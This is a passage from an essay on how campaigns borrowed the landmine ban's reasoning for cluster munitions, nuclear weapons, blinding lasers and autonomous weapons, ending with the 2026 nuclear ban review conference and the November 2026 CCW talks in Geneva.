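By the end of 1997, campaigners could cite the landmine ban as a precedent and copy the way it was negotiated. They could leave the forum where opponents had a veto and write a complete prohibition with whichever governments were willing to join. Opponents of cluster munitions and of nuclear weapons both tried this within twenty years. Cluster munitions leave behind something very like a minefield, so campaigners had little need to explain the comparison. Nuclear weapons hardly resemble landmines, and the governments that have them regard them as the basis of their security.

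### Bomblets as landmines

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, usually called bomblets or submunitions. Armies value it because one round can hit troops or vehicles spread over a wide area. The French Ogre shell, for example, released 63 bomblets over at least 10,000 square metres (Borrie, 2009, *Unacceptable Harm*).

Many cluster bomblets do not explode when they land, because they fall in mud or branches or because a cheap fuse fails. A dud may go off years later when somebody moves it. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973. Perhaps 80 million failed to explode, and Laotian farmers are still finding them.

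Campaigners argued that unexploded bomblets are landmines, whatever armies call them, because they harm civilians in the same way. They argued that a government that had given up mines could not consistently keep using cluster munitions.

Campaigners could not argue that the landmine ban already applied to cluster munitions. The Ottawa treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and bomblets are designed to explode on impact. Campaigners therefore had to use the landmine ban as an analogy and ask for a new treaty. Bomblets that lie on the ground until someone steps on them have malfunctioned, whereas mines are meant to work this way, so armies could offer to build a better fuse.

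Campaigners also objected that even if better fuses made every bomblet explode on time, a weapon that covers a hectare or more would hit whoever is there, including civilians if soldiers fire it at a town. This objection came from the rule of distinction and did not depend on the comparison with landmines.

### Thirty years without a rule

Governments could have acted on cluster munitions much earlier. In the conferences that led to the CCW, a group of seven states led by Sweden proposed banning both napalm and cluster munitions. The 1980 convention restricted mines and incendiary weapons, including napalm, but its protocols did not mention cluster munitions.

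Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, asks why. Napalm and cluster munitions make a good comparison because American forces had used both on a huge scale in Vietnam, both caused dreadful injuries, and the same delegates discussed both at the same meetings. Rosert coded coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1945 to 1980, together with records of the Red Cross and UN talks. The newspapers gave napalm about seven times as much attention as cluster munitions. Reports of protests and other campaigning against napalm were 14 times as common, and statements shaming its users or makers were eight times as common.

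Critics of napalm and cluster bombs appealed most often to the laws of war, calling both weapons indiscriminate and a cause of unnecessary suffering. If grafting onto established law were enough, both campaigns should have made progress. According to Rosert, an argument has little effect when hardly anybody hears it. Napalm was already familiar from the Korean War, and people readily understood the fear of burning to death. Writers on cluster bombs seldom described what the weapon did to a body.

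Some descriptions did exist. The foreword to Borrie's history quotes the American pacifist David Dellinger, who came back from North Vietnam in 1966 with an account of steel pellets that bounced off concrete but were very effective against an eye or a heart. But Rosert found no mention of cluster munitions in the two newspapers' reports on anti-war demonstrations.

Attention is probably only part of the answer. At a 1976 session in Lugano, the proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and delegates moved on to weapons they were more likely to agree on. Military objections therefore helped to keep the subject obscure. But armies also defended napalm as useful, and the United States gave way on it in the last days of the negotiations, partly because of lingering embarrassment over Vietnam.

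Rosert's doctoral project, described in HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, tested whether the norms against napalm and landmines delayed a norm against cluster munitions. A ban on one weapon can make others look acceptable, as Price feared the ban on gas had done for shells and bullets. The landmine treaty makes this somewhat plausible, since its definition of a mine left the bomblets in cluster munitions permitted.

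Attention returned to cluster munitions after NATO dropped them on Kosovo and Serbia in 1999, and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to stop using them until they had agreed on rules. In 2003 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol on clearing up unexploded weapons, but it did not limit cluster munitions themselves. Campaigners, many of them veterans of the landmine campaign, founded the Cluster Munition Coalition the same month.

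In the summer of 2006, Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of the war. UN clearance staff estimated that up to a million bomblets lay unexploded among houses and orchards. When the CCW's members declined to negotiate a ban that November, Norway invited governments to negotiate one elsewhere. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

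### How Britain talked itself into the ban

Britain went to Oslo hoping to keep most of its cluster munitions. Its forces had used them in the Gulf, Kosovo and Iraq, and its diplomats had favoured negotiating through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any agreement would be slow and mild. Fifteen months later, Britain gave up all its cluster munitions. The political scientist Margarita Petrova traced the change in a 2016 article, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*.

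Rhetorical entrapment happens when a government endorses a principle for tactical reasons and then cannot avoid its consequences without looking dishonest. Frank Schimmelfennig used the idea to explain why European Union members that disliked the cost of admitting eastern countries still agreed to admit them. They had spent decades promising a united Europe.

The British government was vulnerable first because of landmines. It had signed the Ottawa treaty in 1997 and taken much credit for it. In a letter leaked in November 2006, Hilary Benn, the minister for international development, told colleagues that Britain could hardly take so prominent a stand against landmines and still defend cluster munitions. A cabinet member was now making the argument that opponents of the weapon had made for years.

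Ministers tried to separate "dumb" cluster munitions from "smart" ones. In March 2007 they withdrew two older types but kept an artillery shell whose M85 bomblets had a back-up fuse to destroy any that failed to explode on landing. Officials said very few would be left unexploded. In making this argument, the government conceded that leaving duds among civilians was wrong and relied on a failure rate that other people could check.

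Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, worked with a former British bomb-disposal officer and a Norwegian military scientist to examine sites in Lebanon where Israel had fired M85 bomblets. In a December 2007 report, they estimated that about one in ten bomblets had failed to explode, whereas tests had suggested a failure rate of one in a hundred. Because British officials had made reliability the test, they could dispute the estimate but not dismiss it as irrelevant.

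In 2006, the Ministry of Defence listed a helicopter rocket that carried nine bomblets as a cluster munition. A year later, when delegates were considering an exemption for weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, the ministry said the rocket was not a cluster munition. Campaigners circulated the two statements side by side.

The second half of Petrova's title refers to the appeal of praise. Campaigners and friendly governments offered Britain the chance to be the major military power that made the treaty possible. In May 2008, while delegates were finishing the text in Dublin, retired British commanders wrote to *The Times* in favour of a ban. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would withdraw all its cluster munitions. It destroyed the last of them in 2013.

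Two other things helped. Brown had replaced Tony Blair midway through the process and had less of a stake in the wars in which Britain had used the weapon. British diplomats also secured a clause allowing members to fight alongside allies who keep cluster munitions, which removed their biggest practical worry, the alliance with the United States. But unlike Petrova's account, neither of these explains why Britain gave up the M85, the type its army most wanted to keep.

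Entrapment also needs an audience that can embarrass the government. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted much the same standard as the British, and promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left fewer than one dud in a hundred. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it had no adequate replacements. Members of Congress and campaigners complained, but the new policy stood.

### What the 2008 convention bans

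Delegates from 107 countries adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and 94 countries signed it that December. It copies the landmine treaty's total prohibition and likewise allows no reservations. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, with extensions available for both. They must also provide medical care and other help for victims on their territory, a firmer duty than the landmine treaty imposes.

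Defining a cluster munition was the hard part. The Oslo declaration covered cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm", and several governments took this to mean that some were acceptable. nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Cluster Munitions* notes that the phrase drew on the legal idea of disproportionate harm, although an army could arguably use the weapon lawfully in some circumstances. A government could therefore have signed the declaration and still argued that its own bomblets were acceptable.

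If the comparison with landmines had been the only reason for the ban, it would have been natural to define the banned weapons as those that exceeded a maximum failure rate, since a bomblet that explodes as intended can't act as a mine later. Some governments proposed roughly that. Evidence from Lebanon badly weakened the proposal by showing that a failure rate measured on a firing range might not hold in a war.

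The negotiators began by defining a cluster munition as any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, and left governments to argue for exceptions. Borrie calls this "shifting the burden of proof". The landmine campaign had made the same change in the argument over military need.

Weapons that scatter only smoke, flares or chaff won an exception, as did those that produce electrical effects or serve purely for air defence. The contested exception covers weapons that avoid both kinds of harm, the effect over a wide area and the danger from duds. To qualify, a munition must meet all five of these conditions:

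- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails.

The last two conditions address the comparison with landmines, and the requirement to find a single target addresses the older complaint that cluster munitions fail to distinguish military targets from civilians. The German SMArt shell and the Franco-Swedish Bonus, which each release two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, met the conditions, but the M85 did not.

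The landmine campaign had refused this sort of compromise when it rejected mines with timers. The 2008 text did let rich armies keep expensive weapons, as its critics said. But a timed mine is still indiscriminate while it is active, whereas a shell with two submunitions that seek out tanks no longer causes the indiscriminate harm people had objected to. The delegates allowed the exception because it followed from the argument they had borrowed.

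### Pressure on the countries outside

Petrova (2019) observes in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* that both bans spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them. In 2011 the United States and Russia supported a weaker agreement in the CCW, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and in effect approved newer ones. About fifty governments blocked it. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. Several large investors had already excluded it from their funds.

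Countries that expect to fight have taken less notice. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) counts 111 countries that had ratified the convention by then, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States were not among them. American officials said that fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail, far below the Russian rate. They evidently still felt obliged to answer the complaint about duds, though it did not stop the delivery. Lithuania, which had never owned any cluster munitions, left the convention in March 2025, a few months before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty.

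### From deterrence to humanitarian consequences

Diplomats had long discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, the theory that no state will attack another if it expects unbearable retaliation. In those terms, the important questions are how many warheads would survive a first strike and whether an enemy believes the threat. Governments without nuclear weapons have little to add, except as allies of a nuclear-armed state.

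In 2007, a group of Australian doctors launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which they modelled openly on the landmine campaign. They belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. They wanted to shift the debate to what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anybody could help the survivors. Doctors could answer these questions as well as military officers could, even if they came from countries with no army.

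The Red Cross committee again acted as gatekeeper. In April 2010 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that no organisation could bring adequate help to the victims of a nuclear attack. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons and obliges five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. A month after Kellenberger's speech, the treaty's members, including those five, expressed concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Campaigners could now quote that statement back to them, as others had done to the British.

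Doctors still argue against nuclear weapons in medical terms. At the UN on 3 December 2026, Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW, began with the principle that guides medicine when an illness has no cure (IPPNW 2026).

### The only weapons of mass destruction without a ban

ICAN based its legal argument on a comparison with chemical and biological weapons. Separate treaties banned possession of each, but no treaty did the same for nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the three. Campaigners called this a legal gap and asked governments to fill it.

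The International Court of Justice had given anti-nuclear campaigners some help. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the judges observed that governments had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, and found none that completely banned nuclear weapons. They thought using them would generally break the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would in an extreme case of self-defence.

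Western governments had compared gas with nuclear weapons, and ICAN used that comparison to argue that nuclear weapons should be illegal because gas was. The nuclear powers found this argument awkward to resist, as they had when Arab governments made it, because they had themselves promoted the category that put the two weapons together.

The argument has weak points. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, have no treaty ban of their own either, so "only" is not quite right. More seriously, the nuclear powers deny that there is a gap, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed to treat five countries differently until they disarm. And the chemical precedent does not show that a ban can come before the owners agree to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and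 both Washington and Moscow helped write the 1993 convention.

### From Oslo to the 2017 treaty

In March 2013, 127 governments attended the first intergovernmental conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, which Norway hosted in Oslo. The five recognised nuclear powers jointly declined to attend, saying the meeting would distract from practical disarmament. Doctors, meteorologists and relief workers described the effects of a nuclear explosion, and the Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body was likely to be able to cope with the emergency.

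At the second conference, in the Mexican state of Nayarit in February 2014, the chair went further and called for a legally binding instrument, arguing that countries had in the past outlawed weapons before eliminating them. The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 governments, including the American and British governments for the first time. Austria ended it with a pledge to work to "fill the legal gap", which 127 states eventually endorsed.

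The supporters then needed a forum without a veto. Opponents of mines and cluster munitions had left the CCW to find one, but supporters of a nuclear ban could stay within the UN because the General Assembly decides by vote. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 a conference in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with 122 votes in favour. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

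The treaty prohibits developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) summarises it. It also forbids members from helping anyone else do these things and from hosting another country's nuclear weapons. Its duties to assist victims and clean up contaminated land, in this case around old test sites, come from the bans on mines and cluster munitions. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

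By December 2026 the nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories. It has gained parties more slowly than the landmine treaty, which had about 150 at the same age. All nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted its first review conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Forty-six other countries attended as observers.

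The conference ended in New York on 4 December with a declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The members set up a scheme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and charities willing to pay for help, but put off creating a trust fund. In the declaration, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". They also asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control while bringing AI into command systems.

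Agreement was easier because everyone taking part already agreed on the main point. By contrast, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include five nuclear powers, had just failed to agree on a result at their review conference for the third time in a row.

### Does deterrence make nuclear weapons different?

On the day the new treaty was adopted, Britain, France and the United States said that they would never join it, that it changed none of their legal obligations, and that it was incompatible with the deterrence that had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years.

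Deterrence gives nuclear-armed states a stronger reply to the humanitarian argument than armies had on mines or cluster munitions. These states say they keep nuclear weapons so that they never have to use them. Evidence about burns and radiation does not refute this, because people who believe in deterrence agree that the consequences would be appalling and think that is why the threat works. A ban that only some countries observe could also be dangerous in a way that a partial ban on mines is not. When the negotiations opened in March 2017, the American ambassador Nikki Haley stood outside the hall with diplomats from about twenty allies and asked whether anybody believed North Korea would agree to a ban.

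The humanitarian argument can meet this reply only by adding the premise that deterrence will one day fail. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African diplomat who presided over the review conference, said that the idea that the weapons could be kept for ever and never used, by design or accident, "defies credibility". *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, supports the premise by documenting 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 on which somebody came near to using a nuclear weapon, often because of a false alarm or a misunderstanding.

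The evidence for nuclear deterrence is that the great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945. Other explanations, such as trade or the memory of two world wars, would also fit, and nobody can rerun the period without nuclear weapons to test them. Blagden could at least compare past wars in his study of landmines, but neither side in the nuclear argument has comparable evidence. A government that is unsure can reasonably ask whether it would be worse to be wrong about keeping the weapons or about giving them up.

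### Stigma without the owners

Opponents also reply that a treaty no nuclear power has joined binds none of the states that matter. Supporters answer that they never expected the nuclear powers to sign at the start. They expect the ban to stigmatize the weapons, so that banks stop financing the manufacturers, allies hesitate to host or plan for the weapons, and voters begin to ask why their country relies on something most of the world has outlawed.

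The American government once took the prospect of a nuclear weapons ban more seriously than its public statements suggest. In October 2016 it sent its NATO allies a paper warning that a ban could affect even countries that did not join, by making joint nuclear planning and visits by ships and aircraft harder. It urged them to vote against negotiations, and nearly all did. This suggests that it expected a treaty to have some effect, although a government lobbying its allies also has reason to exaggerate the danger.

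Some investors have withdrawn from makers of nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in them, citing changes in society and in international opinion. But Norway's state fund had excluded such companies years before the treaty, and since 2022 some European fund managers have loosened their rules on arms makers as governments rearm. The companies are also harder to hurt through divestment than Textron's cluster-bomb business was, because they are mostly large aerospace firms with state contracts and can raise money elsewhere.

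Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, claimed two successes during the 2026 conference. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear-test veterans, and France had widened its law on compensation for test victims. Parke said both governments knew the subject was central to the meeting. The timing suggests the conference may have influenced them, but veterans and islanders had been pressing these claims for decades. Both measures also concern past tests, and neither government has offered to give up any warheads. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, told the conference that the number would probably grow.

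Allies of nuclear-armed states are the best test of the theory, because they could join the ban without disarming anyone. ICAN's polls have found majorities for joining in several NATO countries, though a campaign's own polls are not the strongest evidence. No NATO government has joined. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third in 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, declined to sign it in 2019, and joined NATO in 2024.

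## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: a borrowed reason that fitted and one that did not

In October 1995 the members of the CCW met in Vienna to revise their rules on landmines but failed to agree. At the same conference they banned lasers designed to blind people, which hardly any army had used. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, often cite that ban as proof that governments can outlaw a weapon before it spreads. The CCW's members have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, but in November 2026 they again declined to open negotiations on a treaty.

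### An injury everybody could imagine

Armies became interested in lasers in the mid-1960s. Most military lasers measure distances, mark targets for guided bombs or stand in for gunfire in training. A stronger beam can burn out a tank's sensors or the eyes of a gunner looking through the sight. Some officers liked the idea of such a weapon because a laser is silent, hits at the speed of light, needs electricity instead of ammunition and leaves the enemy alive.

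Delegates to Red Cross conferences in the 1970s classed lasers as future weapons. Napalm, which had already burned a great many people, seemed more urgent. Sweden and Switzerland revived the subject in 1986, this time raising blinding lasers as a separate issue. The Red Cross committee took it up in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years, on the technology, the medicine, the psychology and the law. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe this as a campaign of persuasion. The committee collected evidence and showed it to officials, without shaming governments or trying to rouse the public, while Human Rights Watch drew wider attention to the issue.

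The evidence supported a claim under the rule against unnecessary suffering. An army needs to put enemy soldiers out of action, and a wound that does so for a few months serves that purpose. A laser burn to the retina can last for life. Surgeons cannot repair it, and no artificial eye restores sight the way an artificial leg lets people walk. Supporters of a ban added that people take in 80 to 90% of their sensory information through their eyes, and that suddenly blinded soldiers would probably suffer shock, depression and isolation.

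Opponents replied that it is better to be blind than dead. Senator Reed had defended gas in much the same way in the 1920s, and the reply has some force, since most people would choose blindness. But the rule on unnecessary suffering asks whether an injury goes beyond what the army needs, not whether it is worse than death. The reply also had to overcome a very common fear of blindness. Few people knew anything about laser weapons, but everyone could imagine going blind, and gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

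The borrowed reason fitted blinding lasers closely because they were designed to blind people. Better engineering could not answer the objection, since a more effective laser would blind more people. By contrast, mine-makers could answer complaints about old minefields by adding a timer, and makers of cluster munitions could promise a better fuse.

### The narrow text of 1995

The United States at first opposed a ban. In September 1995, shortly before the Vienna conference, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Americans became leading supporters of a protocol. France and Germany wanted the protocol to prohibit blinding as a method of war, whatever laser an army used. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed for the purpose, so that a soldier whose range finder injured somebody's eyes would not have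 broken the law. The two sides settled on the American version in a closed meeting.

The protocol therefore covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It forbids armies to use or transfer such weapons, but not to make or store them. Lasers that dazzle people for a few minutes remain legal, as do lasers aimed at a tank's sensors, even if they happen to blind the gunner.

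A borrowed reason limits the new norm as well as supporting it. The case against blinding lasers rested on an injury that was permanent and served no purpose, so it gave no grounds for objecting to dazzling lasers, or to blindness an army causes by accident during a lawful action. But the reason did not determine the whole text. France and Germany started from the same rule and wanted a broader ban, but the narrower one prevailed because the Americans insisted on it.

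Rosert and Sauer point out that the protocol is unusual in several ways. Armies had not yet used the weapon in battle, apart from a few early variants. The protocol is the only modern weapons ban based on unnecessary suffering, and so primarily protects soldiers. It also succeeded with less organised campaigning than the landmine ban. This success is weaker evidence for a well-chosen graft than it seems, because none of the protocol's 111 parties (as of May 2026) had to give up much to join. Armies kept every laser they were using, and those whose crews spend their days looking through optical sights had good reason to want blinding lasers banned.

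### What the campaign against killer robots copied

Scientists worried about autonomous weapons formed a committee in 2009. Human Rights Watch took up the subject soon afterwards and came to coordinate the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign began in late 2012 and had 160 member organisations by May 2020. Many of its organisers had worked on landmines and cluster munitions, and they reused the argument from those campaigns. Human Rights Watch's founding report called distinction "arguably the bedrock principle" of the laws of war and said that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with it.

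Rosert and Sauer support the campaign's aim, and Sauer belongs to the scientists' committee. They approve of its coalition-building, lobbying and patient education of diplomats, but think it was wrong to copy its predecessors' argument. Rosert and Sauer think scholars should ask whether a framing suits the thing it describes, as well as the usual question of whether it suits its audience.

Autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatise as a class because stigma works best when people can see which weapons it covers. A landmine is an object that an inspector can pick up and a lawyer can define, whereas autonomy is a function that almost any weapon can acquire and may use only some of the time. In the morning a drone might fly to a target its operator picked, and in the afternoon, after a change of settings, it might find its own. Nobody watching from the ground could tell the difference. Some weapons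 have had this function for years. Ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a target, already selects and attacks without human intervention.

Diplomats have since come to define autonomous weapons by function. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS has handled the subject since 2017. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is clearer than "killer robot", but it covers a ship's missile defences as well as a drone hunting infantry.

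Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Mines take off legs and blinding lasers destroy eyes, but a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. The Red Cross committee's surgeons have no distinctive wounds to count, and a photograph cannot show that no human made the decision to kill. Rosert's earlier work on napalm suggests how much this matters, since newspapers paid attention to the weapon whose injuries readers could picture.

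The campaign chose its name partly to make up for this. "Killer robots" gets into headlines, usually beside a picture of the Terminator, but for years it also let opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction. Laser weapons met the same objection in the 1970s. The objection is weaker now that armies have used armed drones that can strike on their own, though not yet widely.

### If the machine can tell

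Rosert and Sauer's main argument concerns the rule of distinction. They made it most fully a year earlier in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human dignity.

The campaign reasons that an autonomous weapon can obey the rule only if it can tell soldiers from civilians by itself. It would need to understand the scene, for instance whether a man with a rifle is guarding goats or a command post, and whether a soldier with raised arms is surrendering. The campaign argues that civilian status depends too heavily on context for anyone to write it into software, so autonomous weapons are indiscriminate and existing law already prohibits them.

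The argument depends on a claim about what software cannot do, and that claim can stop being true. If engineers build a machine that reliably tells soldiers from civilians, someone who objected to autonomous weapons only because they could not do this will have no objection to it. Listeners will reasonably conclude that the new machine is acceptable, because the campaign told them that this inability was what was wrong with the old one. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than frightened young soldiers do, the rule of distinction even becomes a reason to use it.

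In 2019 Rosert and Sauer thought such progress unlikely but possible, and it is hard to call it unlikely today. Even without it, the argument has a gap, because some battlefields have no civilians. An army could promise to use its machines only at sea, or in a stretch of desert that everyone had left, and the rule of distinction would give little basis for objecting. Campaigners who had asked for a ban would get only limits on where the weapons could be used.

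Rosert and Sauer also object on moral grounds to the argument about civilians, because it implies that machines may kill so long as they kill only soldiers. They think it is wrong to let an algorithm decide to kill anybody.

The precedents were awkward for the campaign against autonomous weapons. Nine years before the expert group on those weapons first met, delegates exempted target-seeking shells from the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and they counted a weapon's ability to find its own target in its favour.

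The United States now argues along these lines. In a paper of 4 November 2026, which the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises, it told the CCW's members that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The campaign's reasoning is also vulnerable to the second point, because if autonomous weapons break the rule of distinction, they are already illegal. A government can accept the campaign's argument and still see no reason to write a treaty.

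### Dignity, or a duty of control

Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, and that when it kills, it treats the person as a data point. This applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and better sensors would not change it. They also expect the argument to appeal to the public, since most people react to killer robots by instinct rather than legal reasoning. Polls at the time found 55% of Americans against such weapons and 71% of Germans against leaving the control of weapons to AI. Researchers have since run experiments on what changes such opinions.

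Rosert and Sauer reply to critics who call dignity vague that "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on both. Other critics say that a dead soldier does not care who decided. Rosert and Sauer answer that it matters to the person dying, whose death is arbitrary if nobody meant it. They think it matters even more to the society doing the killing, which may lose its sense of what it is doing once no soldier has to carry the responsibility. Another objection is that the CCW deals with the laws of war, where dignity counts for little, and they respond that the debate need not stay in the CCW.

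A harder problem for the argument from dignity is that it may condemn too much. An artillery shell cannot understand what a life is any more than an autonomous weapon can, and gunners often never see the people they kill. The human decision to fire the shell doesn't distinguish the two, because a person also decides to launch an autonomous drone. The difference has to lie in how much that person knew and decided beforehand about the target, place and time. The discussion is then about control, with dignity as the reason for caring about it.

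Rosert and Sauer's other main proposal is to place a duty of control on the people who use weapons, instead of banning a class of weapon. They would write "meaningful human control", a phrase from the British organisation Article 36, into the laws of war as a general requirement. This deals with the trouble over definitions, because the duty applies to any weapon and nobody has to decide what counts as a killer robot.

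The difficulty then lies in defining "meaningful". An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a list on a screen is, in a sense, in control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegates arguing over the rival phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which gives armies more discretion. Human control is also a weak norm to graft onto compared with the rule of distinction, which every army's manual contains. Lawyers can find traces of human control in earlier weapons bans and other parts of international law, but no treaty states it as a general rule.

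That is one good reason the campaign started where it did. It took its case to a body that deals with the laws of war, and used a rule that nobody there could reject. Rosert and Sauer agree that machines in 2019 could not tell civilians from combatants. Campaigners also never relied only on the danger to civilians. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, raised dignity in 2013, and Human Rights Watch wrote about it too. By late 2019 the campaign was proposing a positive duty of human control. Now called Stop Killer Robots, it asks for new law "to ensure human control over force" and warns of "digital dehumanisation". It had taken much of Rosert and Sauer's advice, though Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) still opens with the danger to civilians.

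The Red Cross committee makes a version of the argument about civilians that should last longer. According to ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), people who use these weapons probably will not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". The objection is to what the commander doesn't know rather than to how well the machine sees, so a better camera on the drone would not answer it. An army could reply that commanders also send out patrols without knowing whom they will meet, and rely on their training, but a commander can hold a sergeant, unlike a weapon, responsible afterwards.

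### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of the year. In August, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called the conference "the clearest path available" to such an agreement.

Governments could work from a report that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, after three years of talks. It listed measures such as keeping weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limiting the types of target and the time and area of an operation, and being able to switch a weapon off where feasible. It also stated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but it did not say which weapons should be illegal. The Red Cross committee complained that the final version had dropped a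 widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Support for binding rules had grown a great deal since 2020, when Rosert and Sauer counted 30 governments behind a ban. On 22 October 2026, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to *Guardian* reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A week later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine states that abstained. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

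States disagreed about how quickly to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A slower proposal, with majority support, set the deadline at 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document that governments could revise as technology changed, and suggested spending five years on it.

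But under the consensus rule any of the CCW's 128 members could stop a decision. On the Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and the conference never adopted it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the closed meetings of the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but gives an unusually detailed account. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, the sign of disagreement, around every operative part of the proposal. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and by the early hours of Saturday it was an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still provided for delegates to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both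 were gone by half past three.

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when they are also to recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

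The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ministry has a point, because the experts previously only had to collect elements for an instrument and now have to write one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the glass was half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, describing the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

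### What a better argument could have changed

A better argument would probably not have changed the outcome on that last night in Geneva. Most governments already wanted binding rules, whatever the faults of the argument that had persuaded them. The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and an appeal to human dignity at three in the morning would not have changed that.

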